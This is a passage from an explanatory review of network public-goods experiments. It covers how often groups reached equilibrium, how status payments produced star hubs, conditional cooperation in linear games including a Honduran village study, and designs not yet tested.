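In most positions, the total was close to the saturation level. Random choices between 0 and 1 would have averaged 0.5, giving members of the fully linked group a total of 2. The exceptions were the best-connected players on the two uneven networks, who invested about a third of a unit although their neighbours provided more than 1 on average. Some of this investment may have made sense in rounds when the neighbours gave little.

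Groups rarely reached an exact equilibrium. They did so in 5.4 percent of rounds when fully linked, 4.7 percent on the star, 1.3 percent on the triangle with a fourth person and 0.4 percent on the ring. Even allowing for errors of about a tenth, the highest figure was 9 percent. The fully linked group has infinitely many equilibria, so it can easily reach one by chance, and none of those it reached lasted more than two rounds.

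The equilibria that lasted were the ones that theory predicts to be stable, though there were only a handful of cases. In these equilibria, every free rider has at least two contributing neighbours. Three of the 37 groups kept to an exact equilibrium for three rounds or more, always on the star with the leaves investing and the hub free-riding. If small errors are allowed, one group also kept to an equilibrium on the ring for ten rounds, with two opposite players investing.

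Several features of the design may explain why participants coordinated so much less than in Innsbruck. They had 101 options instead of two, and small errors barely reduced their earnings. A participant whose neighbours gave nothing earned 13.9 points by investing 1 and 13.5 by investing 0.8. Contributors also had more reason to resent their role. A lone contributor earned about 14 points a round while a neighbour who invested nothing earned 50, and positions stayed the same for 20 rounds, whereas in Innsbruck a contributor might be a free rider in the next round.

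In the published version of the study, *Network structure and strategic investments* (2012), Rosenkranz and Weitzel report that people's behaviour depended on how many neighbours they had but not on their attitudes to risk. In the 2008 data, people with more neighbours invested less.

### Who becomes the main provider

Galeotti and Goyal's model predicts that when people can choose their links, a few hubs will provide the good for everyone. *Competition for Status Creates Superstars* (van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram, 2014) tested this in groups of four and eight that stayed together for 75 rounds. In each round, participants chose how many units to invest and could pay for links to access other people's investments. Value was concave. In some groups, participants also received a medium or high payment for every link that others made to them. These payments represented the benefits of status,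 such as prestige or a better job.

Without status payments, a star formed in only 10 percent of cases in the last 25 rounds. The hub of a star earns less than the others when there are no such payments, so everyone would rather somebody else took the role. Investment was scattered, and participants had access to less of the good than in equilibrium. On average, they earned less than they could have expected if links had been impossible. Van Leeuwen and colleagues note that two earlier experiments without status payments also rarely produced the predicted networks. These were by Rong and Houser (2012), who used the best-shot version of the game, and by Goyal and colleagues (2013).

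High status payments changed the outcome. In the last 25 rounds, a star formed in 53 percent of cases in groups of four and 86 percent in groups of eight. In most groups, several people competed for links by investing heavily until one of them became the hub. The hub then had to keep investing enough to deter others from competing for the position. Hubs in groups of four invested 97 percent of the amount that would have been best for the group, while hubs in groups of eight, where there were more links to win, invested 173 percent.

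Hubs might also have invested out of gratitude for the payments or a wish to share them. To test this, van Leeuwen and colleagues gave players fixed networks that other groups had formed, so nobody could win or lose links. Only a few hubs in these networks invested more than a selfish player would. Competition to be the hub therefore explains most of the extra investment.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues review some evidence from outside the laboratory, on Wikipedia. Zhang and Zhu (2011) studied times when mainland China blocked Chinese Wikipedia, which made the group of users smaller, and found that people contributed more when the group was larger. A larger audience may make contributing more rewarding, much as extra links did for the hubs, whereas saturation alone would give each person less reason to contribute to a larger group. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) found that contributors did more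 after receiving informal awards.

### Linear games

In a linear game, the saturation number is 0 on every network, so the theory of saturation cannot explain why people give or how the network affects them.

Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, studied a linear game with 24 players, each with five neighbours. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and ran 113 games of ten rounds each. In every round, participants received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. The five networks ranged from four separate, fully linked groups of six to a random network in which few of a person's neighbours were linked to each other. Network structure had no significant effect on average contributions.

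In some games, Suri and Watts added artificial players who either always gave everything or always gave nothing. People tended to give more when their neighbours gave a lot and less when their neighbours gave little, and both responses were equally likely. The positive effect of generous players reached only their direct neighbours.

Economists call people conditional cooperators if they contribute more when others contribute more. Saturation predicts that people will instead contribute less when others contribute more. The direction of people's responses can therefore help distinguish conditional cooperation from saturation. Because the two responses are opposite, results from linear games are also little help in predicting who would free-ride in a best-shot game.

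*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) also found conditional cooperation, in a field experiment with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages. Participants played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. In each round, they received 12 lempiras and chose how much to put into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally, so each lempira given returned 0.4 to the giver. The stakes were high, since a typical rural income is about 50 lempiras a day and participants took home between 98 and 290.

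Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, and people split early into persistently high and persistently low givers. When the other members of a group gave one lempira more on average, a person gave about one lempira more in the next round. Groups were very likely to end with high contributions if about 60 percent of their members gave more than average in the first few rounds.

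People with more friends in their village also gave more. This does not contradict the prediction that well-connected people free-ride, because the benefits did not depend on who was friends with whom. All five members of a group shared the same pool, and participants did not know who was in their group.

In other experiments, links determine only whose contributions people can see. Charness and colleagues describe one by Fatas, Meléndez-Jiménez and Solaz (2010), in which all four members of a group benefited from every contribution but saw only what their neighbours had given. Contributions were 30 to 40 percent higher in fully linked groups and on stars than on lines and rings. Fully linked groups and stars have at least one member who sees everyone else's contribution and whose own contribution everyone else sees. The effect seems to come from being observed, which the theory of saturation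 does not include.

### What these experiments leave untested

None of these experiments combines a yes-or-no choice with a saturation number above 1. In the closest one, by Choi, Gale, Kariv and Palfrey (2011), three people received a good if at least two of them contributed. But the first contribution was worth nothing without the second, so value was not concave, and the links again determined only who could observe whom. People whom others could observe tended to contribute early, while those who could observe others tended to wait.

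The line of five from the Innsbruck experiment would suit a test of larger saturation numbers. If a second contribution within reach were worth 60 points instead of nothing, and contributing still cost 50, k would be 2. It would still be an equilibrium for A, C and E to contribute, with a total payoff of 470. In the only other equilibrium, A, B, D and E contribute and the total is 600. A single mistake could lead from either equilibrium to the other, so the explanation based on mistakes would no longer favour A, C and E. If groups still chose that equilibrium, they would probably have another reason, such as a habit of alternating along the line.

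Tests of saturation have also used small groups, with five people in the best-shot game on fixed networks and at most eight in the experiment by van Leeuwen and colleagues. Charness and colleagues ran sessions on networks of 20 people, but only with strategic complements. On two networks with 27 links, people with at least two neighbours were nearly always active. On a third, with 20 links, activity faded in two of the three sessions. A best-shot game with 20 people would have far more equilibria than the three or four in the Innsbruck networks, and people might find it much harder to settle on one.

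The Honduran study shows that researchers can map friendships and run games with real stakes in many villages. To test saturation there, they would have to let each person's contribution benefit that person's friends and make each further contribution worth less than the one before.
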